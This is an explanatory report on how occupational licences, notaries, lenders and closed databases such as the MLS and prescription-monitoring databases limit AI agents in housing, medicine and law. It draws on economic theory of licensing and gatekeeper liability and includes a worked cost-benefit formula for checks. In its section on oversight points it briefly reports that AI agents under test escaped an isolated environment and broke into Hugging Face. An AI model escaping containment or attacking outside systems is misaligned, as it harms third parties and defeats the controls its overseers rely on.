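# Licences, Required Intermediaries and Closed Databases as Limits on AI Agents

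## How licences, required intermediaries and closed databases stop a software agent

In most countries a person needs the government's permission to do some work for others, such as prescribing drugs, arguing someone's case in court or selling someone's house for a fee. Other laws leave the work open to anyone but require the transaction to go through an approved party, such as a bank or a notary. Some work is open in principle but depends on records that outsiders cannot read. Legislatures and professional bodies wrote nearly all of these rules for human workers, but the rules now also limit what artificial intelligence (AI) systems may do in medicine, law, real estate and finance, even where the software could do most of the job. Most of the evidence on their effect comes from the United States.

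An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks and takes actions in other systems, such as filing a form, ordering goods or paying a bill. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) defines an agent as a system that works out and executes its own sequence of actions, and whose actions change the state of other systems. Sending a bid for a house is such a change, but explaining to a user how to bid is not. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents already in use, counts a system as an agent only if it can reliably use other software at least three times on its own, starting from a general description of the task, though it may still turn to its user for critical decisions.

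Three kinds of legal limit, here called gates, can keep such an agent from completing an act. A licence is government permission that the law requires for doing a defined kind of work for others. In California, for example, anyone who negotiates a house purchase for someone else in return for payment is acting as a real estate broker under *Business and Professions Code section 10131* (as published by Public.Law) and generally needs a licence. A statutory intermediary is a party that the law requires a transaction to pass through, such as a notary. County offices generally record a deed only if a notary has certified the signature. A controlled database holds records needed for the work and is open only to those whom the law or the owner admits. One example is the multiple listing service (MLS), a local database of homes for sale that real estate brokers run for themselves. Each gate has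 a gatekeeper, the person, firm or board whose consent or participation it requires.

### Buying a $400,000 house

Suppose a buyer tells an AI agent to find and buy a $400,000 house. *Americans are turning to AI to survive a brutal housing market* (LaForge, 2026) reported that 37 per cent of Americans would let AI buy their next home with "minimal human involvement". The law requires much more human involvement at some steps of the purchase than at others.

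The agent can do most of the search alone. It can read public listing sites, compare prices and recommend a house, but it cannot query the MLS directly unless the brokers who run the database allow it. By contrast, *Europe just connected listings directly to ChatGPT, Claude* (Palmquist, 2026) describes a major European property network that has made its entire catalogue available inside AI systems.

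The bank Chase tells customers in *How to buy a house without a realtor* (2022) that they do not need a real estate agent, though they must then handle the paperwork and negotiation themselves. An AI agent may therefore recommend a price and draft the offer, and it can probably send a binding one. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 of the 50 states have adopted, software can make a contract on a person's behalf with no human review, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. California's version, which FindLaw reproduces, covers even a deal between two programs that no individual knew about. But a person may be able to get out of the contract if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct an error. The Forum was also writing about shopping rather than house sales, and a seller would be taking a risk by pulling a house off the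 market without hearing from a human buyer.

The buyer next needs a mortgage. If the buyer puts down 20 per cent, a lender has to supply the other $320,000, and only the lender can complete this step. The AI agent can collect payslips, fill in the application and compare lenders. Federal rules require states to license individuals who take mortgage applications and negotiate loan terms as a business, though bank employees can register instead (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *§ 1008.103 Individuals required to be licensed by states*). Under the CFPB's *Appendix A to Part 1008*, those rules don't cover a person who only passes the borrower's completed form to a lender, so they presumably don't cover the buyer's software either. PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026) describes how lenders also use AI agents, to shorten application times and handle routine servicing.

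Before it pays out, the lender wants assurance that the seller owns the house and that nobody else has a claim on it. A title company searches the records and insures the result. An AI agent may read the public land records and flag an unpaid debt secured on the property, but it cannot issue the insurance policy. In *AI has entered the title industry*, the insurer First American Title describes AI as a way to spare its professionals administrative work. The company could lose business to AI, so its description is weak evidence of how much of the title check software could do.

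A software agent may prepare the papers for a property sale and book the signing appointment, but it cannot do the signing. The seller signs the deed and the buyer signs the mortgage, normally before a notary. *Notary Basics* (2026), from the Property Records Industry Association (PRIA), lists the usual elements: the signer appears in person or by an authorised technology, proves their identity, and swears an oath or acknowledges the signature. Under the Utah Legislature's *Notary Amendments* (2026), a notary is an "individual" whom the state has commissioned, and the signer is also an individual, so software cannot fill either role. The two may meet by live video, but the notary must record the session and keep the recording for ten years. PRIA's *2026 Bill Tracking Report* (2026) lists a state law, in force since October 2026, that prohibits remote notarisation of deeds for certain transactions.

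Last, the buyer's $80,000 has to leave a bank account, and a bank must identify its customer before it opens one. The AI agent cannot be that customer, but it may prepare the transfer and, if the bank permits, trigger it from the buyer's account. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that companies whose agents already buy ordinary goods tend to add confirmation prompts and limits on purchase size. These safeguards would probably apply to a house deposit too.

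Some people in this chain are there because customers want them, not because the law requires them. In a Bank of America study that Fortune (2026) reported, more than half of prospective buyers preferred a human for things like tours and legal or contractual advice. Removing a legal requirement changes little where customers would hire a person anyway.

### The customer's tool and the public provider

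How far these limits stop a software agent depends largely on whose agent it is. Robert Levine, a Florida homeowner, used ChatGPT as his own tool for most steps of selling his own house. Angelo (2026) told the story in *A man let ChatGPT sell his home*, under a headline about a sale in five days at $100,000 above every agent's estimate. American Banker's *What happens when you use ChatGPT to sell your home?* reports that no rule specifically prohibits AI in home sales, though the professionals it quotes doubted that savings are assured.

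Suppose a company advertises an AI agent that will sell anybody's house for a fee. California's definition of a broker depends on acting "for another or others" and for compensation, which closely describes the company. The software could not qualify as a salesperson instead, because the California Department of Real Estate's *Business and Professions Code* requires a salesperson to be "a natural person". The state exempts lawyers serving a client and people who hold the owner's power of attorney, but not if they use the exemption to evade the licensing law, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Business and Professions Code*.

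Whether someone needs a licence under the mortgage rules depends on loyalty as well as payment. Recommending a lender counts as negotiating a loan if the recommender has a duty to, or an incentive from, someone other than the borrower. A referral fee from a lender can therefore make the borrower's adviser more likely to need a licence.

In August 2026 a federal appeals court considered whether an AI assistant is a tool of its user. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser with an assistant that shops on Amazon at the user's request. The assistant takes screenshots in the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions, so only the user's computer exchanges data with Amazon's. Amazon had refused permission and sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. A district court granted Amazon an injunction. The Ninth Circuit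 threw it out, reasoning that the statute concerns access by a person and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person" (quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr, 2026). On that reading, the user had accessed Amazon.

The ruling helps AI agents less than it seems to. It concerned only a preliminary injunction, and the case returned to the district court after the Ninth Circuit refused a rehearing in September, according to the marketing site Everything-PR. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) stresses that the judges left room for a different result where an agent has more autonomy or where the developer's servers contact the website directly. Website owners can also still enforce their terms of service. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes how hiQ, a company that copied data from LinkedIn, won in the Ninth Circuit on the hacking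 statute but then lost on breach of contract, ending with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against it. An MLS whose terms prohibit automated access could presumably sue for breach of contract too.

A bill now before the Senate would give users a right to send an agent in their place. According to the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), which summarises a draft of the bill, large online platforms would have to admit agents on the same terms as the user. Only agents registered with the Federal Trade Commission would qualify, so registration would be a new barrier. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) sees the bill as a move towards treating agents as intermediaries, and observes that it leaves open when an agent can legally bind its user. The bill would also give an agent no more access than its user already has, so a buyer who cannot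 open the MLS could not send an agent to read it.

Some litigants want courts to treat a chatbot as the provider of a licensed service. The insurer Nippon Life has sued OpenAI over a woman named Dela Torre, who, according to the complaint, filed 21 motions with ChatGPT's help after settling her claim. Nippon Life argues that this help amounted to unlicensed practice of law, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law.

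### Roles that the law reserves to humans

Licences are only part of the picture. Will Rinehart (2026), in *Human-by-Law*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, sorts the legal limits on automation by what the human is there to do:

- Who may act. An occupational licence is the strongest exclusion, in Rinehart's view, because a machine cannot qualify for one.
- Who must be present. Freight trains in the United States need two crew members on board, where European countries have gone to one.
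- Who decides. Software may summarise all the evidence, but a doctor must make the final diagnosis.
- Who controls the machine. Airliners need a pilot and a copilot, even when automated systems do much of the flying.
- Who bears responsibility. Corporate officers certify regulatory filings, and a securities firm must supervise its trading algorithms.

These rules differ greatly in what they cost an AI developer. A rule about responsibility can leave nearly all the work to software, provided that someone answers for the result. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) explains that a California statute rejects the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A staffing rule, by contrast, adds a worker's wage to the cost of running every train, however good the software gets.

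The law does not always reserve the most important role for licence holders. In the house purchase, the most important decision is arguably whether the borrower qualifies, but the CFPB does not count making that decision as offering or negotiating a loan. The loan originator's licence mainly covers dealings with the borrower.

Rinehart's list omits controlled databases, which exclude any person or software not granted access. He also underrates the tools customers use for themselves. Americans may generally represent themselves in court, and Dela Torre's 21 motions suggest how much a litigant can do that way, so Rinehart's example of a superintelligent lawyer that needs a human lawyer to file the motion doesn't always apply. His broader point still holds. By his count, about a fifth of jobs require formal certification, and legislatures keep adding human roles. In the past year, seven states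 passed laws that require human involvement in decisions on insurance coverage or reimbursement.

### Rent and oversight

Gatekeepers usually charge a fee. Part of it covers what it takes to get anyone to supply the service. Anything above that, earned because the rules keep competitors out, is rent. In *Occupational Licensing Run Wild*, a paper strongly critical of much of American licensing, Berliner, Greenberg and colleagues (2017) describe rent as profit above the competitive level, made possible by laws that limit competition. Suppose a broker charges $10,000 on the $400,000 house, and equally careful people would do the same work for $6,000 if they were free to enter the trade. The rent is $4,000. If an AI agent then takes over the preparation and cuts the cost of the whole service to $1,000, but the fee doesn't change, the rent rises to $9,000.

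An oversight point is a gate at which someone can detect a harmful act by an AI agent and stop it. A notary who sees on video that the signer is confused and refuses to continue does both, while an auditor who finds the fraud a year later only detects it. The gate also has to be on the route the agent takes. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents under test had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents carried out the attack, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. No licence or notary stood in the way, because breaking into a server, unlike recording a deed, doesn't require anyone's signature.

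Regulators and firms can let AI agents do restricted work without removing the restrictions. With sign-off, a licensed human approves work an AI system has prepared, as when a broker reads and sends an offer the software drafted. In a sandbox, a regulator suspends certain rules for a named firm, for a set time and on conditions. For instance, a state might let one company's agent negotiate house purchases for a year if the company reports every complaint.

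The remaining questions are how much these gates slow AI agents down, and whether they work as oversight points or mainly protect the gatekeepers' income. One gate can both protect customers and overcharge them. A broker who charges $4,000 more than a competitive market would allow may also be the person who notices that the seller does not own the house. That check is useful, but its usefulness does not show that the broker's fee has to be so high.

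## Economic theory: when a legal gate protects the public and when it protects its keeper

The main economic argument for licensing is that buyers often can't judge quality before they pay. A house buyer can rarely tell a careful broker from a careless one, and a patient choosing a surgeon has the same problem. The main objection is that the people who write and run the licensing rules often work in the trade themselves.

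### When buyers cannot judge quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that ignorance about quality can destroy a market even when buyers and sellers would both gain from trading. His example was used cars, the bad ones being "lemons". Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between $0 and $20,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Owners know how good their own cars are, but buyers know only the average. At a price of $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on sale is then worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, so nobody pays $10,000. Cutting the price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them. At any price, the average car on offer is worth only three-quarters of that price to a buyer, so no trade takes place. If buyers could see quality, every car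 could be sold, for an average gain of $5,000.

Akerlof counted the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers among the remedies, along with guarantees, brand names and restaurant chains. Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, modelled a licence as a minimum quality standard and found that it raises welfare in some markets. In the car example, suppose inspectors ban every car worth less than $8,000 to its owner, which is 40 per cent of them. All the other owners will sell at $20,000. Their cars are worth an average of $14,000 to them and $21,000 to buyers, so buyers will pay that price. The gain averages $4,200 across all the cars, including the banned ones, out of a possible $5,000.

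The standard works here because the inspectors can see what buyers can't. A licensing exam is a much rougher check, since it measures what someone knew on the day and not the work they do ten years later. AI agents are in one respect easier to inspect than people, because a regulator could test an agent on thousands of sample cases before admitting it, though the result might not hold once the developer updates the model.

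Akerlof's result also depends on good sellers having better alternatives, so that they leave first when the price falls. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger agreed with Leland that the lemons problem is general. But Metzger tried the opposite assumption, that better suppliers give up less by staying, and found that Leland's case for licensing does not always hold under it. Metzger concluded that a lemons problem alone is not enough to justify a licence.

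The economist Jonathan Berk goes further, telling Stanford GSB (2018) that prices already fall to reflect the presence of charlatans, and that standards that force them out reduce competition and raise prices. His model implies that consumers lose even when a public agency only tells them which providers are good. But prices also fall in Akerlof's market, and the lower prices drive good sellers away. Berk's argument is more convincing for a trade whose competent members would stay at the lower price.

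Brand names may protect customers of AI agents better than they protect customers of human professionals. A developer that sells one agent to millions of customers has more to lose from a bad reputation than a broker who sells twenty houses a year. But reputation depends on customers reporting their experiences, and Arbel (2024) argues in *Reputation Failure* that they report too little because a review mostly benefits other people. Customers also can't easily write an accurate review of a contract whose defect will appear only when someone sues.

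### Who sets the standard

Now suppose the owners of the best cars choose the minimum and raise it to $18,000. Only a tenth of the cars can be sold, and the average one is worth $28,500 to a buyer. If buyers have enough money, they bid the price up to that level. The owner of a $20,000 car then gains $8,500, compared with $1,000 under the lower standard. But the average gain from trade across all the cars, including those that can't be sold, drops from $4,200 to $950. Leland likewise concluded from his own model that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high.

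Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, argued that licensing usually protects the licensed trade. Legislators say they license a trade to protect the public, but the pressure to do so "invariably comes from members of the occupation itself". Barbers think about the rules of barbering all year, while their customers rarely do. Friedman cites a count by the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn in which licence holders filled every seat on 75 per cent of American licensing boards. *Economics of Occupational Licensing*, an older study published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, similarly reports that the complaints about unlicensed practitioners, and about the barriers that kept them out, did not come from consumers.

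Friedman's alternative for most trades is certification. The state, or a private body, vouches for the people who pass a test, but anyone may do the work. In most states at the time, for example, anybody could practise as an accountant, but only people who had passed the exam could call themselves certified public accountants. If certified practitioners charge too much, customers can hire uncertified ones. Friedman concedes that private certifiers may struggle to get paid, because buyers pass the information on for free, and that this could justify government certification. He also finds some appeal in one argument for full licensing, that bad work can hurt people who never agreed to it, and gives the example of an incompetent doctor who starts an epidemic.

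Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, proposed a general theory that an industry usually acquires regulation for its own benefit, and that any trade with enough political power will try to control entry. Cash from the government would be simpler, but it would attract newcomers who would share it. Industries also want the state to hold back substitutes. In the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a 7,000-pound load if they served two or more railway stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one and so did not compete with the railway. Damage to roads can't explain that difference. An AI agent that drafts contracts is also a substitute, in this case for a lawyer's time, so Stigler's theory predicts that lawyers will lobby against it.

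Stigler's statistical evidence on licensing is weak. He tested whether states licensed an occupation earlier if it was larger or more concentrated in cities, since both should make organising easier. Across 11 occupations, more than half of the estimated effects were not statistically significant, and he wrote that the results "are not robust". A comparison of professions in 1960 fits his theory better. On average, about 40 per cent of members of licensed professions worked for an employer, compared with 88 per cent in unlicensed ones. Stigler's explanation is that employers have the money and the motive to fight a licence that would raise their costs, while scattered customers don't. If he is right, AI developers and the large companies that buy from them could become the organised opposition that licensed trades have mostly not faced.

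Later writers have accepted more of the theory than of the evidence. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) calls the evidence of political distortion overwhelming but denies that regulation is always worse than the problem it treats. Another ProMarket essay describes Stigler's empirical work as crude and notes that political scientists had already described industries using regulation against competitors. According to *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, the economist Andrei Shleifer has argued that the growth of regulation in the twentieth century was efficient. Berliner and colleagues, however, point out that a barber needs 280 days of training or experience in Maryland and 630 in Idaho. The difference suggests that something other than public safety influences the requirements, although they would also vary somewhat if legislators were honestly guessing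 at the right number.

Leland and Friedman disagree less than their reputations suggest. Friedman accepts that buyers may lack information. According to the Healthcare Economist blog's summary, Leland accepts that certification would probably do better than licensing even where licensing helps. The two sides differ in their assumptions about who chooses the standard. The case for licensing depends on the standard being chosen by someone who wants to maximise the total gain, which in the car example means picking something near $8,000. Friedman and Stigler assume that the trade will choose, and Friedman doubts that any procedure can prevent it. This matters more for AI agents than for most newcomers, because a board deciding whether to admit them may consist entirely of people whose work the agents would take.

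### Whether a gatekeeper can stop an AI agent

A minimum standard keeps bad providers out altogether. An oversight point has a different job, which is to stop particular harmful acts, and legal scholars have a separate theory for that. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise private parties who could have disrupted someone else's misconduct by withholding their cooperation, such as an accountant whose client commits fraud. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the four conditions that Kraakman set. In plainer words:

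1. The misconduct is serious, and workable penalties on the wrongdoer don't deter it.
2. Private parties have too little reason of their own to stop it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else the wrongdoer could go.
4. Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman had people and companies in mind as the wrongdoers. Penalties can't deter an AI agent in the usual way, because it has no money or liberty to lose. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that an agent has no registered legal identity through which consequences could reach it or the person behind it. But penalties can still work when that person is known. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes liability for the companies that design, deploy and supervise agents. The European Union already does this in part. According to *Data Governance for Generative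 and Agentic AI* (2026), a directive that member states must put into national law by December 2026 makes software producers strictly liable for defects, including those that arise from what a system learns after release. So the case for a gate is strongest when nobody can find the person behind the agent, when that person can't pay, or when money can't repair the harm. A fraudster abroad who uses an agent to steal houses fits this description much better than a large developer.

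Some gatekeepers act without a legal duty to do so. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that banks have begun to block other companies' agents from customer accounts because the banks cannot tell what the customer authorised. A bank has an obvious motive if it might have to refund the money. A notary has only a weak private incentive to catch fraud. If an agent uses forged papers to arrange the sale of a house, the forger pays the notary and the real owner, who is absent, bears the loss. A legal duty could add protection in such cases.

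Reliability is probably the hardest condition for a gate to meet. A human fraudster turned away by one notary may try another, but each attempt takes time and carries some risk of arrest. An agent can approach hundreds of notaries in an afternoon. If each gatekeeper independently catches 60 per cent of harmful requests and one approval is enough, an agent that tries five gatekeepers gets through about 92 per cent of the time. A shared record of refusals would help, but only if gatekeepers could recognise when the same agent or user had returned.

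*Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, criticises earlier theory for assuming a single gatekeeper when most business deals pass through several who depend on one another. If a lender, a title company and a notary each independently caught 60 per cent of frauds, only about 6 per cent would get past all three. In practice they would probably miss many of the same frauds, especially if each believed that another had checked.

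The cost of detection depends on the gatekeeper's role. Zittrain describes Kraakman's three gatekeeper roles. A whistleblower alerts the authorities, a bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, and a chaperone knows clients well enough to monitor and influence their conduct. Software can do much of a bouncer's work, such as matching a name against a list. Chaperoning an agent is expensive because someone has to understand a long series of actions that the agent completed in seconds.

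Badly designed liability can also discourage gatekeepers from checking what passes through them. In 1991 the online service CompuServe escaped liability for a subscriber's defamatory newsletter because the court thought it had no reason to know what the newsletter contained. In 1995 a court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher, with heavier responsibility, because Prodigy screened what its users posted. Zittrain notes that the Prodigy court recognised that the company might now prefer to be more passive. A rule that made brokers liable only for the AI-drafted offers they had read would similarly tempt them not to read the offers. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024) identifies another weakness in gatekeeper liability, a doctrine that stops a company which took part in wrongdoing from suing the professionals who failed to prevent it, and recommends that courts rethink the doctrine so that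 those professionals face a real threat of liability.

### What one check is worth

Gatekeepers make mistakes in both directions. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, complains that traditional theory concentrates on misconduct and pays little attention to the rights of the people whom gatekeepers control. Kraakman did count costs to innocent third parties, according to Zittrain, but his four conditions don't show how to weigh those costs against the harm prevented. A simple formula can do that:

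Net value per request = p·s·H − (1 − p)·f·V − c

Here p is the share of requests that are harmful, s is the share of harmful requests that the gatekeeper catches, and H is the harm each one would do. The gatekeeper refuses a share f of good requests, each worth V. Checking each request, good or harmful, costs c.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 0.5 per cent of requests are harmful and each would do $20,000 of damage. The gatekeeper catches 60 per cent of them but also refuses 5 per cent of good requests, which are worth $100 each. Checking a request costs $30. Out of 10,000 requests, 50 are harmful and the gatekeeper stops 30, which prevents $600,000 of damage. It also refuses about 500 good requests, at a loss of roughly $50,000, and the checks cost $300,000. The net benefit is about $250,000, or $25 a request.

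If the gatekeeper catches only 20 per cent of the harmful requests, the net value drops to about −$15. The check breaks even at a catch rate of around 35 per cent. So a signature from someone who barely reads the file can be worse than no check, even though it stops some fraud.

If detection is again 60 per cent, but the AI system's own safeguards refuse most harmful tasks first, so that only 0.1 per cent of the requests reaching the gate are harmful, the net value is about −$23. The gatekeeper catches the same share of harmful requests as before, but there are far fewer to catch, and every honest customer still pays for the check. This result calls for some caution, because people who plan a fraud can choose an agent without safeguards. If gatekeepers could tell the agents apart, it would make sense to check requests from those without safeguards and let the others through unchecked.

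The calculation so far treats the whole $30 as a cost to society. Suppose instead that the check takes $10 of someone's time and the other $20 is rent. Customers lose that $20 and the gatekeeper gains it, so it is not a net cost to society.

| Invented case | Harm prevented per request | Loss from wrong refusals | Net value at the $30 fee | Net value at the $10 real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% harmful, 60% caught | $60 | $5 | +$25 | +$45 |
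| 0.5% harmful, 20% caught | $20 | $5 | −$15 | +$5 |
| 0.1% harmful, 60% caught | $12 | $5 | −$23 | −$3 |

In the first case, the gate is well worth having, even though each customer overpays by $20. Customers as a group would be better off without it only if the fee rose above about $55. In the second case, customers would gain from abolishing the gate as it stands, but they would gain slightly more from keeping it and letting competitors bring the fee down to $10. The last case is the only one in which the check is a waste at any realistic price.

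Treating rent as a pure transfer understates the harm gatekeepers cause. Stigler argued that an industry gains less from a grant of power than everyone else loses. For instance, the industry spends some of the rent on lobbying to keep its privilege, and some customers go without the service.

The formula leaves out those missing customers because it counts only the requests that people make. Someone who would value having a contract checked at $25 won't pay a $30 fee, so they never make a request. This omission matters more as AI gets cheaper. When preparing a document cost $500, a $30 sign-off fee deterred few people. If an agent prepares it for $1, the fee is nearly the whole price, and many small jobs may never get done. How many depends on how much real gates raise prices, which we can't determine from theory.

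Deterrence strengthens the case for the gate. The 0.5 per cent is the share of requests that are harmful when people know that a gatekeeper will look at them. If abolishing the gate would double that share, the gate is preventing another 50 harmful acts for every 10,000 requests. That benefit is worth $100 a request, more than everything else in the calculation combined. Gatekeepers like this argument, but it's hard to test because nobody can count the frauds that people decided not to attempt. Deterrence should also be weaker against an agent that can try again at almost no cost.

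The formula also does not account for who suffers the harm. If the $20,000 falls on the customers themselves, Friedman has a strong answer, which is to tell them which providers have passed a test and let them decide whether the check is worth $30. If it falls on strangers, such as the owner of a house that someone else sells, customers get nothing back for the check they pay for. Honest customers would skip it to save money, and dishonest ones would skip it to avoid being caught. A voluntary check would then protect almost nobody, even when a compulsory one is worth $45 a request.

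## Legal texts and lawsuits: who may treat patients or give legal advice

Americans may represent themselves in court, so an AI agent working as its user's own tool can help take a lawsuit all the way to a judge. In medicine, the agent can't replace the licensed prescriber its user needs to get drugs such as antibiotics. In both fields, a court may also find that a company offering such an agent to the public is doing licensed work without a licence. This is known as unauthorised practice, and it can be a crime or grounds for an injunction.

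### What counts as practising medicine

Individual states license American doctors and define medical practice very broadly. Section 2052 of California's Business and Professions Code makes it a crime to diagnose, treat or prescribe for any physical or mental condition without a licence, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and possible imprisonment. New York's Education Law covers much the same acts. Unlike California's definition of a real estate broker, neither definition depends on payment, so offering a medical chatbot for free doesn't exempt it.

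Read literally, these words cover a parent who tells a child that it has a cold. The difficult cases for AI lie between general information and a judgement about one patient. A chatbot that lists the symptoms of a heart attack gives the same information as a first-aid book, but one that analyses a user's heart trace and names the disorder comes much closer to diagnosis. California exempts unlicensed healers, such as herbalists, if they disclose in writing that they are not doctors and get the client to sign. But the exemption refers to a "person". Healers also lose it if they prescribe drugs or advise a client to stop taking a prescribed one, so it would be little help to the maker of a chatbot that gave such advice.

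A licence's scope of practice is the set of acts it allows its holder to perform. Doctors may prescribe nearly any drug, and dentists may prescribe for dental conditions. Nurse practitioners may prescribe alone in some states but need an agreement with a doctor in others. These are all human professions, but Utah has waived its rules for a few AI firms, and a bill in Congress would let AI qualify as a prescriber.

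Federal law adds two limits. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer it, so the states mostly decide who may prescribe. The rules for controlled substances, such as opioids, are stricter. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registers prescribers, and its regulations define an individual practitioner as a doctor, dentist, vet or "other individual" whom the law permits to dispense these drugs. Someone else may fill in an electronic prescription, but only the registered prescriber may sign it, using two separate proofs of identity that the prescriber may not share. An AI system could therefore prepare opioid prescriptions for many patients, but a human would still have to sign for each patient.

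The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software itself. A program is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, if the professional can review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover programs that give the same advice directly to patients. Developers therefore have a reason to keep a clinician between the software and the patient even where no licensing board would object to leaving the clinician out. A general-purpose chatbot may avoid device regulation if its developer doesn't promote it for diagnosis, even though people use it for that.

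### Health records and prescription databases

An AI agent acting for a patient can read more of the patient's medical records than it can change. Under the main federal medical-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), patients have a right to a copy of their records, usually within 30 days. Federal standards for medical-record software also require an interface that lets an app chosen by the patient fetch the data. A patient can therefore log in and let an AI agent collect test results from several hospitals. HIPAA mostly stops protecting the copy once the app has it, because the law binds hospitals and insurers but generally not the makers of consumer apps.

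If the agent finds a mistake in the patient's record, such as an allergy the patient doesn't have, it can draft a correction request. The hospital may refuse if it considers the record accurate. A developer that wants its system to write in the record has to work for the hospital, under a contract that makes the developer responsible for protecting the data.

Prescription-monitoring databases are much more restricted. Each state keeps one to record the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense, so a doctor can see that a patient asking for opioids got some from three other doctors last month. California requires prescribers to check its database before first prescribing most controlled drugs to a patient, and at least every six months during treatment. Prescribers and pharmacists can look patients up, and many states let them authorize staff to do it for them, but a patient's AI agent has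 no such access.

This database could be valuable for oversight because it shows a pattern that no single patient's file contains. But keeping AI systems out of it may make them worse at the job. A system that drafts an opioid prescription without seeing the other three prescriptions must rely on a human to look them up.

### New laws aimed at AI in medicine

Most of these statutes predate chatbots, but since 2025 legislatures have passed others that expressly mention AI. The strictest of these cover therapy. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as of November 2026.

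In August 2025, Illinois banned anyone from offering therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for notes and scheduling but not for therapeutic communication with clients, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law exempts self-help materials and peer support, so a company might try to market its chatbot as a wellness aid.

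Nevada's law, also from 2025, forbids AI providers to claim that their systems can provide mental health care. It also forbids them to offer a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as such care if a human did it. That wording probably doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot that users consult about depression. These bans may therefore restrict specialist products, which a developer could test on patients, more than general ones that nobody designed for therapy. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the company behind Ash, a therapy app, had made roughly this complaint to Illinois users after that state's ban. The company had a commercial interest in this argument, but the wording of the laws supports it.

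California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 903, in its 2026 session. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, report that it would forbid offering psychotherapy through companion chatbots, including by claiming that the chatbot "is a therapist". In mid-September, the governor had not yet decided on the bill, and Ruder's later list does not include California.

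Rules against posing as a clinician restrict AI developers less, because they limit only what a product may be called. Since January 2026 California has barred AI developers from using titles, letters or phrases that suggest a licensed human is providing the care. The developer of a chatbot called "Dr Anna, MD" could comply by renaming it, without changing what the software does.

According to Tobey and colleagues, AB 1979, another California bill from the 2026 session, would bar healthcare providers from using AI to "independently perform" a clinical function that state law reserves to licence holders, or to advise unlicensed staff to perform it. Without the second restriction, a clinic could hire a cheaper worker to carry out whatever the software recommended. A companion bill, AB 2575, would protect workers who override the software's recommendations. It would also stop developers and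 clinics from using the worker's choice as a defence when a patient sues over harm from the software.

Insurance is the other main target. Texas's SB 815, passed in 2025, prevents insurers from using AI to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination", as Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. A qualified human has to decide that a treatment is unnecessary or experimental, and the state insurance department may audit how insurers use AI. The ban covers only refusals. If software approves 90 of 100 requests, a human has to review only the other ten, so the rule requires human review where a mistake would hurt the patient most.

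Doctors' associations have promoted many of these limits. The Texas Medical Association backed SB 815, and in 2026 it adopted a policy against AI as an independent tool for diagnosing or prescribing. The American Medical Association then called for AI tools to work at the direction of the treating physician. Friedman would have expected doctors' associations to support these limits. Patients also gain when an insurer can't refuse their surgery automatically, but a rule that every AI diagnosis must go through a doctor protects doctors' income even if it doesn't protect patients.

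### Legal information and legal advice

Legal practice is, if anything, defined more vaguely than medical practice. In Illinois it includes preparing court papers and legal instruments "of all kinds" and, in general, all advice to clients on matters connected with the law. This definition comes from a 1933 decision that Nippon Life (2026) quotes in its complaint against OpenAI. Courts have narrowed such definitions by letting anyone provide legal information while reserving legal advice to lawyers.

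If a state allows six years to sue over a credit-card debt, anyone may publish that fact. But it is legal advice to tell a particular debtor that her debt is seven years old, that the claim is therefore too late, and that she should raise this in her answer to the lawsuit. In *Designed to Cross* (2026), published by Stanford Law School, the technology lawyer Eran Kahana says a system crosses the line when it goes from comparing information to reaching a tailored conclusion about one user's legal situation. He says ChatGPT did this when it told Graciela Dela Torre, the woman at the centre of the Nippon Life case, that her lawyer's advice was wrong.

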